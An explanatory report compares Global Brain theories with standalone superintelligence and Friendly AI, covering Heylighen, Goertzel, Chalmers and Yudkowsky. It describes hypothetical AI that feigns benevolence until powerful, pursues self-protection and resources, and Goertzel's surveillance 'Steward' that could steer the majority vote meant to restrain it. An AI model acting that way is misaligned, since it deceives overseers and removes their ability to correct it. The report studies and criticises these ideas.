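# The global brain as a safer path to AGI than a standalone superintelligence

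## The idea of a global brain and the fear it answers

The Global Brain is an intelligence that a school of cyberneticians and AI builders believes is emerging from the world's people, computers and data stores as they interact over the Internet. (Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in complex systems, living or built.) Since the 1990s, members of this school have argued that superhuman intelligence will, or should, arise in this network rather than in a single AI system. Responding to a fear older than the Internet, several of them also argue that this would be safer, because an intelligence made partly of people would stay tied to human goals, while a machine that thinks by itself might not.

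### A machine that improves itself

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine than people can, and its successor could design a better one still. The resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good called the first such machine the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Yudkowsky, an American AI theorist, starts his later study *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* from Good's paragraph, and much of his work on risk concerns that condition.

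Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a machine that can reach complex goals across many domains at or above human level. Superintelligence is a stronger notion. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) defines it as any intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including social skills. He leaves open how it might be built, so a network could be superintelligent. Good, however, had in mind a standalone superintelligence, a single AI system that far exceeds people and does not depend on them to think or act.

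Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit founded in 2000. According to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, the institute spent several years mostly writing for the public, trying to influence intellectuals and co-hosting a conference, the Singularity Summit; in 2013 it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and turned chiefly to technical research. Its most compact case for concern is a short paper, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Shulman and colleagues, 2010). The paper describes two opposing pressures in an intelligence explosion. Each improvement makes the AI a better researcher, but the easy improvements come first and later ones are harder. Yudkowsky and his colleagues expect the first pressure to win, at least for a while. If software is the bottleneck, there may be enough hardware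 to run many fast copies of the right program by the time somebody writes it. Human intelligence is also a poor guide to the upper limit, since humans are merely the first species able to build a technological civilization, and possibly the least intelligent that could.

They argue that a powerful AI could endanger people without malice, because human survival takes scarce resources that the AI may have other uses for. If it could harvest all the available solar, chemical and nuclear energy, and using that energy for something other than keeping people alive served its goals better, people would probably die. They draw on Stephen Omohundro's "basic AI drives", which are subgoals that serve almost any final goal, such as self-protection and gaining resources. They add that an unsafe AI might imitate benevolence until it was strong enough to stop pretending, so good behaviour early on would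 be weak evidence of good goals.

The institute's answer was Friendly AI, which *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. The hard part is keeping the AI beneficial. In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) argues that designers may not rely on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, because such solutions fail once the AI outgrows them, and that they should assume nobody can restrain it by force. Safety therefore has to depend on the AI's goals. Yudkowsky and colleagues accordingly define Friendly AI by benevolent motivations that are reliably stable under self-improvement, and they use Gandhi to explain this stability. If Gandhi were offered a pill that he knew would make him want to kill people, he would refuse it because he does not now want people killed. An AI with good goals would likewise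 refuse to give itself bad ones, as long as it could correctly foresee the effects of each change to itself.

But someone has to give the AI good goals at the start, and human values are too complicated to write down as a list. They also change over time. The same paper observes that an AI programmed with the explicit values of 1800 might now be fighting to bring back slavery. The paper therefore suggests an AI that learns values by watching people and asking them questions, and that perhaps does what people would have told it to do if they knew everything it knows.

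Both the Global Brain school and the Friendly AI school want human values in the machine, but they differ over how the values get in. Yudkowsky thinks the designers must solve the problem in advance, in one system, before that system is beyond correction. In a Global Brain, people would keep supplying the goals day by day because they would be parts of it, and if their morals changed, its goals would change too. The attraction is that, if this works, nobody has to solve the Friendly AI problem. The two schools also had ties to each other. Yudkowsky's 2001 book carries an endorsement from Ben Goertzel, who had already helped to found the Global Brain Group.

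### A brain made of people and computers

Heylighen and Lenartowicz (2017), in *The Global Brain as a model of the future information society*, define the Global Brain as the distributed intelligence emerging from all human and technological agents as they interact via the Internet. They describe it as a nervous system for society. On this view, humanity is a superorganism, an organism whose parts are themselves organisms. Principia Cybernetica Web's *The Global Brain FAQ*, which Francis Heylighen wrote in 2000, compares industry to a metabolism because it takes in ores, water and oil, turns them into goods, carries the goods to where people need them, and recycles or excretes the waste.

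*Conceptions of a Global Brain*, Heylighen's 2011 review, divides the long history of the idea of a global brain into strands. One includes the Victorian philosopher Herbert Spencer, who held that society is an organism but saw a "cardinal difference" between societies and animals. An animal's consciousness is concentrated in one small part of it, while a society's is spread through all its members, so Spencer's social organism had, in effect, no brain. Another strand concerns knowledge. In 1938 H. G. Wells proposed a "world brain", a permanent encyclopaedia that a large staff would keep up to date and everyone could consult. He hoped it would dissolve human conflict into unity. The Jesuit palaeontologist Pierre Teilhard de Chardin gave the idea a spiritual form, the "noosphere", a network of thought that would enclose the earth and in which humanity would reach a sort of super-consciousness.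 Peter Russell, a British physicist interested in Eastern religions, updated Teilhard's ideas in a 1982 book and coined the phrase "global brain".

Valentin Turchin, a Russian-American computer scientist, contributed the concept that did most to turn these ideas into a theory. In 1977 he described the "metasystem transition", in which separate systems become parts of a larger one with a new level of control above them. Single cells became multicellular animals this way. Turchin predicted that people would join into a "superbeing" in the same way, with their nervous systems directly connected.

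Heylighen builds on these earlier ideas but is surprisingly critical of them. The German complexity theorist Gottfried Mayer-Kress had argued that a new level of organization appears at around ten billion components, which was, by his count, about the number of neurons in a brain and nearly the number of people on earth. Heylighen points out that the brain has more like a hundred billion neurons. He also dismisses as wishful thinking the whole spiritual strand's assumption that a global brain will appear if people just communicate enough. He takes seriously evolutionary biologists' view that such transitions are rare because any cooperative attracts free riders, who take the benefits and contribute nothing. He concedes that humanity is not yet a superorganism.

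Heylighen's own remedy, which he worked out with the social scientist Donald Campbell, is conformity. In a group whose members imitate one another, the majority presses its rules on the minority, the free rider is usually a minority of one, and groups with cooperative rules outcompete the rest. Cooperation should therefore spread as communication spreads across the globe. This is in some tension with the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ, where he answers the charge that a Global Brain would be a hive mind by saying that it draws its intelligence from the diversity of its members, and would be no smarter than one person if everybody chose alike. The two positions may be compatible if people conform on the rules of cooperation and differ on everything else, but it is not clear what would keep the pressure to conform within those bounds. His own research centre does not treat cooperation as settled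 either. CLEA's *Latest events* announces a seminar for October 2026 in which Clément Vidal argues that a biological, cultural and institutional "planetary cooperation barrier" blocks the integration of the earth into a cooperative whole.

Unlike Wells and Teilhard, the 1990s researchers had a network to work on. Heylighen and his doctoral student Johan Bollen designed algorithms to make the web learn as a brain was thought to learn. When a user visits two pages in close succession, the link between them gains weight, or a new link appears. Links that nobody reinforces may eventually drop from view. Pages that people use together thus become connected without an editor deciding that they belong together. In the FAQ, Heylighen sharply distinguishes this work, which aims to enhance the intelligence people already have, individually and together, from AI, which aims to create an independently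 intelligent system.

Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, is a research professor at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel. In 1996 he and Goertzel, an American mathematician who was developing algorithms for an Internet-wide intelligent system, founded the Global Brain Group, a discussion circle that Turchin, Russell and Mayer-Kress joined. The Global Brain Institute followed in Brussels in 2012, with Heylighen as its director. According to CLEA's *global brain and the future information society*, a donation from the Yuri Milner Foundation made it possible to set up the institute within CLEA, the university's interdisciplinary Centre Leo Apostel. Part of the institute's task was to model the network mathematically, as people and devices that pass problems and opportunities along until somebody can deal with them.

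Viktoras Veitas and David Weinbaum came from this institute. Their *Living Cognitive Society* (2016) treats society as a cognitive system in its own right and ends with a proposal for distributed governance. Goertzel instead set out to build an AGI, mainly through OpenCog, an open-source project that combines several AI methods around a shared store of knowledge. He and Joel Pitt, who worked on OpenCog with him, wrote about how to make such a system safe. Goertzel kept up his connection with Brussels, though. According to IEET, a technology think tank where he was a fellow, he gave a lecture at the Global Brain Institute in December 2015.

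### Emergence, value and dependence

These writers rely on three separate claims when they say that a global brain would be safer than a standalone superintelligence. A search engine that ranks pages by how many other pages link to them can show how the claims differ. Millions of people write links for their own reasons, and the engine counts the links.

The emergence claim is that superhuman intelligence will arise in the human-machine network before, or instead of, arising in a single AI system. The search engine is a small example. Its ranking draws on more reading than anyone could do in a lifetime, and nobody composed it. The claim extends this a very long way, from finding pages to solving problems and making decisions in general. The search engine outdoes every librarian at one task, but that is still far from Bostrom's standard of outdoing the best human brains in practically every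 field.

According to the value claim, such a network would take its goals from the people in it. For example, a page rises in the ranking because people thought it worth linking to. In the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ, Heylighen compares the network to a market, whose overall goal is to satisfy demand, meaning what the public collectively desires. He expects the network to serve minority wishes as well, such as more early jazz for one user and more baroque music for another. He admits that markets also produce unintended slumps, inequality and pollution, and that a Global Brain might likewise need occasional regulation.

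The market comparison also obscures the fact that somebody owns the search engine and chooses its ranking rule. Peters (2019), in *Wiring the global brain*, calls the Brussels programme's account incomplete because it leaves out who owns the undersea cables, which carry 99 per cent of Internet data. He relies on an analysis which found that Google, Facebook, Microsoft and Amazon used over half of international bandwidth, and that the number of cables they partly owned had grown eightfold in five years. Those figures are from 2019, but the objection does not depend on them. If a few firms decide what the network rewards, its goals come much more from some of the people in it than from others.

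The last claim, dependence, is that the network would continue to need people as working parts. If people stopped writing pages and links, the search engine would soon have only old material to rank. Heylighen expects this need to last because, he argues, evolution builds on tested parts rather than discarding them, so something plus a brain will always be greater than that thing alone.

He tends to treat the last two claims as one. Asked in the FAQ whether the Global Brain could escape human control, he answers that all its members control it, and that it would cease to exist if people decided to stop using it. But depending on people is not the same as being controlled by them. A dairy farm would close without its cows, but the cows do not set its aims. A superintelligent network could likewise need people for their labour, data or attention without serving them. This is already possible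 with search engines, where an owner who ranks pages for advertising revenue needs human links just as much as one who ranks them for usefulness.

The network's dependence on people gives them power over it only if they can withdraw, and Heylighen's other predictions suggest that withdrawing would be hard. He expects those who join the Global Brain to gain such an advantage that everyone else must imitate them or be left behind. If so, each person who leaves would give up a large advantage and change nothing, and only humanity acting together could carry out a threat to switch the whole network off.

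A system could also have human values without needing humans. A search engine that had learned from people's past judgments might keep ranking pages much as they would wish, even if they added no new links. Whether that is safe depends on whether its values stay the same as the engine changes, which is the old problem of Friendly AI. Heylighen comes close to saying this. He writes that people could in principle give the web's algorithms the ability to improve themselves, but they would then have to make sure the algorithms did not develop in unwanted ways.

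The safety argument therefore needs at least the emergence claim and the value claim. The network's good values would help little if a standalone superintelligence arrived first. Even if the network came first, its human parts would not protect people if it pursued other goals. Dependence matters mainly because it might keep the value claim true over time.

This report first covers four proposals that combine these claims in different ways. Heylighen argues that superintelligence will be distributed from the start. Goertzel describes a mindplex, a mind made of minds, in which the whole and each member have their own awareness. Goertzel and Pitt propose building an AGI but tying it closely to the Global Brain. Veitas and Weinbaum expect a world of many minds with none of them in charge. All four proposals face the objection that people are slow, so a fast network would come to bypass them.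 Evidence from electronic markets, teams of people and machines, large language models and networks of AI agents partly shows how far this already happens.

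## Heylighen's argument that superintelligence will be distributed

Heylighen made his most direct case for the emergence claim in a dispute with the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers's 2010 paper *The Singularity* restated Good's intelligence explosion as a short argument with numbered premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which step fails. He used "AI" for a machine at human level, "AI+" for one above it, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the smartest people as people are beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI roughly within centuries, that AI will lead to AI+ within decades, and that AI+ will lead to AI++ within further decades. Each premise holds only if no catastrophe, resource shortage, decision not to build successors or other obstacle intervenes.

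Heylighen's reply, *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), was one of 26 commentaries on the paper. He accepts that superhuman intelligence is possible, but argues that it can emerge only in a distributed form, as the Global Brain. This is stronger than the emergence claim, which could be true if the network merely came first, because Heylighen holds that a standalone superintelligence will not arrive at all.

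### The sealed machine

Heylighen compares an AI that develops in isolation to a "brain in a vat", the philosophical thought experiment about a brain kept alive in a tank and fed signals by a computer. Chalmers had invited the comparison when he considered confining an early AI to a simulated world, unable to act on the real one, until people knew whether it was safe. Heylighen doubts that such an AI would ever become intelligent enough to need confining.

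Heylighen bases this argument on the situated and embodied view of cognition, which holds that intelligence develops through constant interaction between a body and its surroundings. A woman crossing a crowded square, for example, repeatedly turns her head, sees something new as a result, and changes course. She gets most of the information she needs from her surroundings and can correct her mistakes almost at once. A machine sealed off from the world has only the information its designers put in, and could rearrange it forever without finding out which parts were false.

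In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), Chalmers counts Heylighen among the commentators who express scepticism without really engaging his premises. Chalmers argues that if intelligence needs a body and a culture, builders can supply them, either by putting the AI in a robot and surrounding it with other intelligent systems or by simulating a brain together with its physical and social environment. This would take more computing resources, and he allows an extra century for it, though he admits that his timetable is not science.

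Chalmers has the stronger argument on this point. A machine may need rich contact with the world without needing people to think with. A robot that handles objects has such contact, and so does a program that can run experiments and read the results. Heylighen's argument therefore counts against the machine in the vat, but not against a standalone superintelligence that can interact with the world. His argument also raises a safety problem, because if an AI can become superintelligent only through contact with the world, then confinement is not a safe way to build one, and anyone who wants one has a reason to end the confinement.

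Heylighen also argues that an intelligent system needs values, because it must prefer some outcomes to others to tell which problems are worth solving. In his view, human preferences are products of evolution and experience, and programmers cannot simply write them in. Yudkowsky found this difficulty alarming, but Heylighen concludes that an AI without values would not know in which direction to improve, so its supposed intelligence explosion would slow down and converge. Chalmers calls this point intriguing, but notes that the only reason Heylighen gives is that values require a rich environment, and an AI that has such an environment escapes the difficulty.

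If values come from evolution and experience, as Heylighen's argument holds, a sealed machine would lack them, but an AI at large in the world would form values from its own experience. That experience would have little in common with that of animals that must eat, sleep and raise children. This suggests that the AI's values would be strange, which is cause for concern. A network that includes people would start with some human values, but its machines would also gather experience, and Heylighen's argument gives no reason to expect people's values to prevail over those of the machines.

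### The repeated square root

Heylighen also argues that self-improvement in a closed system has diminishing returns. His example is to start with 100 and repeatedly take the square root, which gives 10, 3.16, 1.78, 1.33, 1.15 and so on, approaching 1. He suggests that a process that works only on its own output tends to settle down in the same way, so a program with nothing to improve but itself would soon be making changes too small to matter.

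But the sequence settles because of the function he chose. Doubling is just as closed a process, and it gives 100, 200, 400, 800 and never levels off. Squaring is a closer comparison, because it leaves 1 unchanged, as the square root does. Starting from 1.1, repeated squaring gives 1.21, 1.46, 2.14, 4.59 and 21.1, and the numbers keep growing. Starting from 0.9, it sinks towards zero. A process settles on a value when each step shrinks the distance to it. The square root roughly halves a small distance from 1, taking 1.02 to about 1.01, while squaring roughly doubles it, so the numbers move away from 1.

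The example is also odd because the numbers fall from 100, and a program that found its new version worse would presumably keep the old one. Starting from 0.01 would illustrate Heylighen's argument better, since the sequence then rises through 0.1, 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75 towards a limit of 1 that it never passes. Self-improvement may well follow this pattern, but it may also be like doubling. Arithmetic alone can't be used to decide between them, because the answer depends on how much each improvement increases the system's ability to design its successor.

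Another commentator, the AI researcher Drew McDermott, raised a similar difficulty. He argued that if each gain in intelligence is exponentially smaller than the one before, the total will reach a limit, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. Chalmers replies that his definitions rule this out because they require every step to be at least a certain fixed size. That is correct, but it leaves open whether the next step of that size will always be possible.

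Chalmers's case rests on his proportionality thesis: among systems of a certain class, an increase in intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems they can design. He admits he has no conclusive argument for the thesis, and he regrets that none of the commentators concentrated on it. He is optimistic because he thinks small differences in design ability tend to produce much larger differences in what gets designed, and that smarter systems will find new methods instead of exhausting old ones.

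He also reports a parody that supports Heylighen better than the square root does. After a talk at Berkeley, a teacher in the audience observed that Good's reasoning applies equally to teaching. A superteacher would be one whom we teach to surpass every existing teacher. Training teachers is a kind of teaching, so a superteacher could train still better teachers, and a "teaching explosion" would follow. This explosion is hard to believe in, because a teacher who is 10 per cent better than a colleague need not produce pupils who teach 10 per cent better than the colleague's, and the brain's capacity eventually sets a limit. AI design may differ in the relevant respects, since its builders can change the hardware as well as the lessons, but the parody still shows that a process can feed back on itself without exploding.

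Even if intelligence has a limit, Heylighen's argument works only if that limit is low. Chalmers imagines a being that could do in a second what hundreds of geniuses on the Manhattan Project did in five years. Such a being would be far beyond any human or laboratory, even if it thought no better than those geniuses and differed only in speed and scale.

### The gap that does not close

Heylighen's fourth argument is that any advance that helps a single AI helps the network just as much. Faster chips and better algorithms would also be available to the Global Brain, which already has everybody's knowledge and every other machine. Because the network starts ahead and both gain by the same amount, it would stay ahead even if there were no ceiling on a single AI's intelligence.

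Suppose that abilities add up, and that the people in the network have 1,000 units of ability and a single AI has 1, for a total of 1,001. If the AI then grows to a million units, the network that includes it has 1,001,000. The network is still more capable than the AI, as Heylighen predicts, and its lead is still 1,000 units. But the human share of the total has fallen from 99.9 per cent to 0.1 per cent. His argument can therefore be correct even if the "distributed" superintelligence is nearly all machine.

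The argument also assumes that advances spread. But a company can keep its best system to itself while that system learns from everything other people publish, so advances spread only from the network to the single AI.

In 2012, Heylighen could at least point to the record of standalone AI, which he said showed "little or no spectacular progress". He discounted IBM's quiz champion Watson because people had written the knowledge it used. Progress since then is strong evidence against his argument. METR, a group that tests AI systems, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) reports 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, released in 2023, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released in 2025. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) reports at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos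 Preview, though METR considers its tasks unreliable as a measure beyond 16 hours.

Self-improvement has begun as well, though people still supervise it. In a post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic (September 2026) says that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. Anthropic's own models made those ratings, and six months is too short to tell whether the process will level off. These systems learned from human writing and still work under people, so none is yet a standalone superintelligence. But Heylighen's case rested partly on the lack of progress in single AI systems, which have since advanced a great deal.

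### Traces, links and challenges

To explain how billions of people and machines could think together with nobody in charge, Heylighen starts from stigmergy, which means coordination through traces left in a shared medium. An ant carrying food home lays down a scent. Other ants follow the scent and add to it, forming a trail that no ant planned. On Wikipedia, an unfinished article can serve the same purpose as the scent. One person leaves a claim without a source, and months later a stranger notices and adds one, though the two never have to meet or agree on a plan. In February 2026, Heylighen introduced stigmergy in his newsletter, *The Self-Organizing Universe*, as the most important concept his readers had never heard of.

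The network accumulates both good and bad traces, so it also needs a way to select among them. In the 1990s, Heylighen and Bollen designed web links that gained weight with use. *The Global Brain*, a summary of Heylighen's later theory, extends that principle to people and devices, which find and reinforce useful connections and drop unproductive ones. Heylighen expects this to steadily increase coordination and reduce conflict.

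He built a model called challenge propagation on this principle. A challenge is a problem, question or opportunity that agents must process to gain a benefit or avoid a penalty. The agents are people and devices, connected by directed links that each have a weight. Challenges travel along these links from agent to agent until they reach one that can deal with them. A link's weight increases when agents benefit from the challenges it carries.

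A farmer might photograph a diseased leaf with an app that fails to recognize the disease and forwards the picture to a regional adviser. He does not recognize it either, but he knows a plant pathologist who does. Her answer saves the crop and strengthens the links along the route, so the next similar picture reaches her sooner. After enough cases, the app may send such pictures to her directly. The network stores what it has learned in these routes, and no participant needs an overview of the system.

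This is attractive support for the emergence claim because it explains how a large group could solve problems that no member could solve or even assign. The Global Brain Institute set out to build a large-scale simulation of it. But such a simulation can at most show that routing improves under the rules its makers chose, and better routing falls short of superintelligence. If no agent can solve a problem, passing it around more efficiently will not help unless the agents can also combine partial answers into something new.

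The value claim gets weaker support, because the outcome depends heavily on what counts as a benefit. A factory and its customer may both profit from a deal that poisons a river, and the link between them gains weight even though people downstream are harmed. Unless somebody counts that harm, the network learns to repeat such deals. Challenge propagation does not support the dependence claim, because it treats people and devices alike. If a program learns to identify leaf diseases faster than the pathologist, the photographs will go to the program and her links will weaken.

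### The return to Eden

Heylighen makes his boldest forecast in "Return to Eden?", a 2013 paper that he later announced to his mailing list (2015) as a chapter in a book edited by Ben and Ted Goertzel. According to the abstract, reproduced in P2P Foundation Wiki's *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, the coming Global Brain would have practical versions of four divine attributes. It would know everything people need to solve their problems, be available anywhere at any time, provide any product or service at negligible cost, and aim at the greatest happiness for the greatest number. Extrapolating from existing trends, Heylighen concludes that these capabilities are likely within the next few decades. People would return to the abundance and peace of the Garden of Eden, and the network would support and challenge them to develop their abilities.

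A summary in HuffPost (2014) matches three of the promises to technologies. AI, online courses and a web that machines can interpret would bring omniscience. Cloud computing, wearable devices and everyday objects connected to the Internet would bring omnipresence, and robots and home fabrication would bring omnipotence. Omnibenevolence has no comparable technology. The summary, although enthusiastic, concedes that this attribute is the hardest to justify with mechanisms, and relies on the correlation that educated, wealthy and well-connected people appear to be less violent.

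However, omnibenevolence is the most ambitious form of the value claim. If the correlation holds, it gives some reason to expect that people in the network will treat each other better, but it does not show that the network as a whole will aim at their happiness. A company's behaviour also depends on its rules and incentives, so it may do harm even when its members are kind and well educated.

Heylighen's timetable is also doubtful. The economist Robin Hanson had suggested to Chalmers that ordinary cultural and economic growth, together with the slow rise in IQ scores, would by itself raise intelligence without limit. Chalmers replies that IQ scores rise by about three points a decade, or about 90 in three centuries, which is enough for AI+ at most. He grants that cultural and economic development may be more powerful, but sees little reason to expect it to raise a whole community's intelligence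 within centuries by as much as the difference between a mouse and a human. Heylighen's argument, unlike Hanson's, relies on the Internet to speed up the process. He would still need to show that the Internet could produce such a rise within decades, when Chalmers doubts it would happen within centuries.

Heylighen does not think the road will be smooth. He lists four main dangers:

- failures that cascade from one part of a tightly connected system to the next;
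- "psychological parasites", which spread from mind to mind and make people lose touch with reality;
- a loss of human abilities through an unnatural, passive way of life;
- a conservative backlash against changes that come too fast.

Heylighen thinks nobody can predict the exact impact of any of these, because the system is non-linear and a small disturbance may have a large effect. He recommends precautions, including a "global immune system".

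The list was shrewd for 2013, and its first two dangers arise from the same connectedness that is supposed to make the network intelligent. The parasites are especially troublesome for Heylighen's theory. If people enjoy a false story and pass it on, they get some benefit from the link that brought it, and reinforcement may strengthen that link just as it strengthens a useful one. The list leaves out the danger that the network, or a powerful machine within it, could pursue goals that conflict with those of people. Heylighen mentions out-of-control "superintelligent robots" elsewhere, but as an example of the gloom that his optimistic scenario is meant to balance.

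In *The Global Superorganism*, Heylighen (2007) argues that his model points towards "increasing freedom and diversity", in response to another fear many readers have, that a superorganism would treat people as an animal's body treats its cells. The superorganism's control system is distributed and works through the market. Heylighen takes the idea of control from the psychologist William Powers, who held that an organism acts to keep what it perceives close to what it wants, much as a thermostat does with temperature. In a market, a shortage raises the price, the higher price draws in suppliers, and supply moves back towards demand without anyone ordering it. Such a system works better when people specialize, so their differences are useful to it.

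This is a fair answer to the fear of a dictator at the centre. It is less convincing about pressure from all sides, because Heylighen himself relies on such pressure when he expects conformity to keep free riders in check. In *Updates About Superorganisms, Holospheres … and AEONs?*, the political scientist David Ronfeldt cites Heylighen as a leading example of a style of thought that he believes always ends in a super-cooperative world under a single system of planetary government. Ronfeldt finds this vision nice but improbable, and thinks these writers would do better to study forms of organization than to look for society's organs.

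Cadell Last, who also worked at the Global Brain Institute, later applied the idea of a distributed singularity to politics. In a passage in P2P Foundation's *From Ephemeralization and Stigmergy to the Global Brain*, he criticizes a presentation on advanced AI that Bostrom gave at the United Nations in 2015. Last complains that Bostrom discussed only existential risks and the need for rigid control, which in practice would lead to rule by small, centralized elites. Last would instead build large political collectives on distributed mechanisms that go beyond the state and on open access that goes beyond capital. He is right that fear of AI can be used to argue for concentrating power. But the danger Bostrom described might be real even if central control is a bad remedy for it, and Last would then need a distributed remedy that works.

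### People in the longer term

In his reply to Chalmers, Heylighen concedes that in the longer term "the need for individual humans may diminish", and that the network may gradually find other ways to do what people do for it. This is the most important point in the reply, at least for the question of safety. Twelve years earlier, in the Principia Cybernetica Web FAQ, he had expected the need for humans to last.

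This doesn't affect the emergence claim, since a network could become superintelligent with people in it and need them less afterwards. But the dependence claim becomes temporary, because people would be necessary only while the Global Brain developed, and how long that lasted would depend on how quickly machines took over their tasks. The value claim can then no longer rely on the dependence claim, and the network faces the Friendly AI problem of how to keep good values while changing. Gandhi could protect his values by refusing the pill, but it is harder to say what would protect the values of a network that has no centre and keeps reorganizing its own links.

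Heylighen, Shima Beigi and Clément Vidal published *The Third Story of the Universe* (2024), which presents an evolutionary worldview for Teilhard's noosphere. In March 2026 Heylighen wrote two newsletter essays about large language models, AI systems trained to predict text. "Why LLMs are Not Sentient" is subtitled "and Why That Matters for Existential Risk", and the other essay discusses AI's lack of goal-directedness. Together they recall his 2012 argument that machines have no values of their own. A lack of sentience offers limited reassurance, because a system can pursue harmful goals without feelings. Omohundro's basic drives require a system that pursues some aim effectively, and that aim can come from its training or a user's instructions.

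Another of these essays proposes a role for people in the age of AI, which is to cultivate the noosphere by growing information instead of consuming it. This advice fits well with his earlier warning about passive lives, but it would revive the dependence claim only if machines could not grow the information as well by themselves.

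## Goertzel's mindplex and the partial merging of human and machine minds

Heylighen's Global Brain has no centre, so no part of it could guard its values while the rest changed. Goertzel wanted to give it a centre. His *Mindplexes* (2003) defines a mindplex, a name Yudkowsky suggested, as an intelligent system made of other intelligent systems. Each member has its own awareness and runs itself, but the members constantly exchange large amounts of information. The collective also has its own awareness and a powerful means of controlling itself.

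Goertzel calls this awareness a "theater of consciousness", a phrase he takes from the psychologist Bernard Baars. In the AI system he was designing at the time, the phrase referred to the small, shifting set of items that used most of the system's resources at any moment and that all its thought processes could work on together.

Goertzel disagreed with people who told him that human minds or human groups already fit the definition, because one level dominates in each of them. A healthy mind may have many parts, even something like several personalities, but the whole dominates them. In a social group, the members dominate. A committee may reach a decision that none of its members wanted, but its thinking takes place in their heads and stops when they leave. In a mindplex, both levels would be extremely powerful and neither would dominate. Goertzel does not explain what would keep them in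 balance. He expected to learn the psychology of mindplexes by building some, and had little faith in guesses made beforehand.

### Two routes to a mindplex

Better communication might connect people so tightly through a central AI system that this system became the awareness of the whole. Alternatively, AI systems might communicate so richly with one another that they formed a mindplex without people. Goertzel thought both would probably happen, with a mindplex of AIs acting as one member of a larger mindplex that includes humanity.

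Goertzel worked out only the AI route in detail, for an AGI design called Novamente. His team had programmed about a quarter of the design. A Novamente system stores knowledge as a web of nodes and links. The meaning of a node lies mostly in its links to other nodes, whose meanings lie in further links, so a system would have to send a copy of its whole mind to convey one thought accurately. His solution was a shared vocabulary kept on a server. To tell another system that a certain mushroom is dangerous, a system could use the server's entry for "dangerous". If it meant something slightly different, it could describe the difference using other entries, and stop once the agreed meanings were close enough to its own.

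Goertzel would turn such a community into a mindplex by giving the server a full mind, with its own feelings, goals and motivations. This mind's contents would be a kind of weighted average of the members' thoughts, and it would influence the members by changing the language they think in. Something similar might happen to people. Goertzel writes that the AI at the centre of a global brain would not force anyone to do anything, but that anyone who wanted to use the same databases, mailing lists and vocabularies as other people would have to use its products, and so take part in its activities.

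This is a weak guarantee of freedom, because people would lose as much by leaving a mindplex as by leaving Heylighen's network. A mindplex would also have a central mind that could exploit this to pursue its own goals.

Goertzel places the mindplex in a three-phase history of the global brain. In the first phase, which had already begun, computers help people to work and talk together. In the second, the Internet becomes a coherent mind or a set of such minds. One sign of this phase, he suggests, will be that people can no longer explain one part of the Net, such as a website or a virus, without referring to the whole. The third phase is the Singularity, when technology changes the nature of intelligence beyond anything people can now understand. Present-day culture would then matter about as much as a goose's psyche matters to modern society.

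In this history, AGI helps to create the superintelligent network. Goertzel leaves some room for self-organization, but he worked on building an AGI that would turn the Internet into a mind, and on ensuring that its goals were good. The emergence claim therefore gives less reason to expect safety here than in Heylighen's version. Whoever puts an AGI at the centre of the network must still solve the Friendly AI problem of giving it the right values.

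### The Singularity Steward

A year later, in *Encouraging a Positive Transcension*, Goertzel (2004) found a use for the mindplex. He worried that genetic engineering, or machines that build things molecule by molecule, might become so easy to use that one moderately intelligent person could destroy all life on earth. He argued that people would not give up such useful technologies, that education would not cure them of violence, and that safeguards could work only if somebody watched everyone everywhere.

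He therefore considered giving the job to an AGI, which he called a Singularity Steward or "AI Big Brother". Its goal would be to preserve human life roughly as it is, with less disease and hunger, and to stop people from developing anything that could wipe them out, including self-improving AI. Meanwhile, it would study the dangerous technologies very slowly with selected scientists. This was his fallback plan. He preferred to let AI improve itself if research showed that the risk was acceptable.

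Several features are meant to make the Steward safe. It would be only slightly smarter than people, and it would want to stay as it is. Goertzel considers this much easier to achieve than keeping an AI's goals good while it rewrites itself. It would make itself smarter only if an outside threat appeared, such as an alien invasion. It would depend on people for its survival. Its hard-wired code would permit a move towards a Singularity only if the Steward and the vast majority of people agreed.

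Heylighen expected evolution to keep the network dependent on people. Goertzel's Steward, however, would depend on them only because its builders designed it that way, and whoever controlled it could later remove that dependence.

Goertzel was excited about the Global Brain in the late 1990s but later lost some of his enthusiasm because it seemed dull compared with a full Singularity. The idea of the Steward, a machine that guides humanity, revived his interest. He reasoned that such a machine ought to draw on humanity's thought, intuition and feeling, so he wanted to build it as a Global Brain Mindplex. An AGI would collect the thoughts of everyone on Earth, combine them into larger ideas and add ideas of its own. It would then pass the results back to people and collect the new thoughts they had in response. In a drought, for example, it might combine what farmers know about soil with what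 engineers know about pipes, propose a plan that neither group had thought of, and revise the plan when villagers objected. Goertzel hoped that such a system could help create the rational and ethical institutions that people have failed to create by themselves.

This loop weakens the majority safeguard. The Steward may act only if most people agree, but it also supplies many of the ideas they use to make up their minds. It could spend years leading people toward a particular answer. The vote restrains the Steward only if people form their opinions at least partly without its help. The loop also makes stability harder, since a mind that continually absorbs the thoughts of billions of people can hardly stay the same. The Steward's builders would have to protect its basic goals from what it learned, while still letting it learn enough to be useful.

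In Goertzel's plan, the Steward would analyse huge amounts of surveillance data to identify people plotting against the established order. It might scan brains worldwide in real time for murderous thoughts and thoughts about self-modifying AI. In extreme cases it might alter the brains of rebellious AGI researchers. Goertzel admits that the plan conflicts with his own values, but thinks it may be the best option if nobody can predict what self-improving AI would do.

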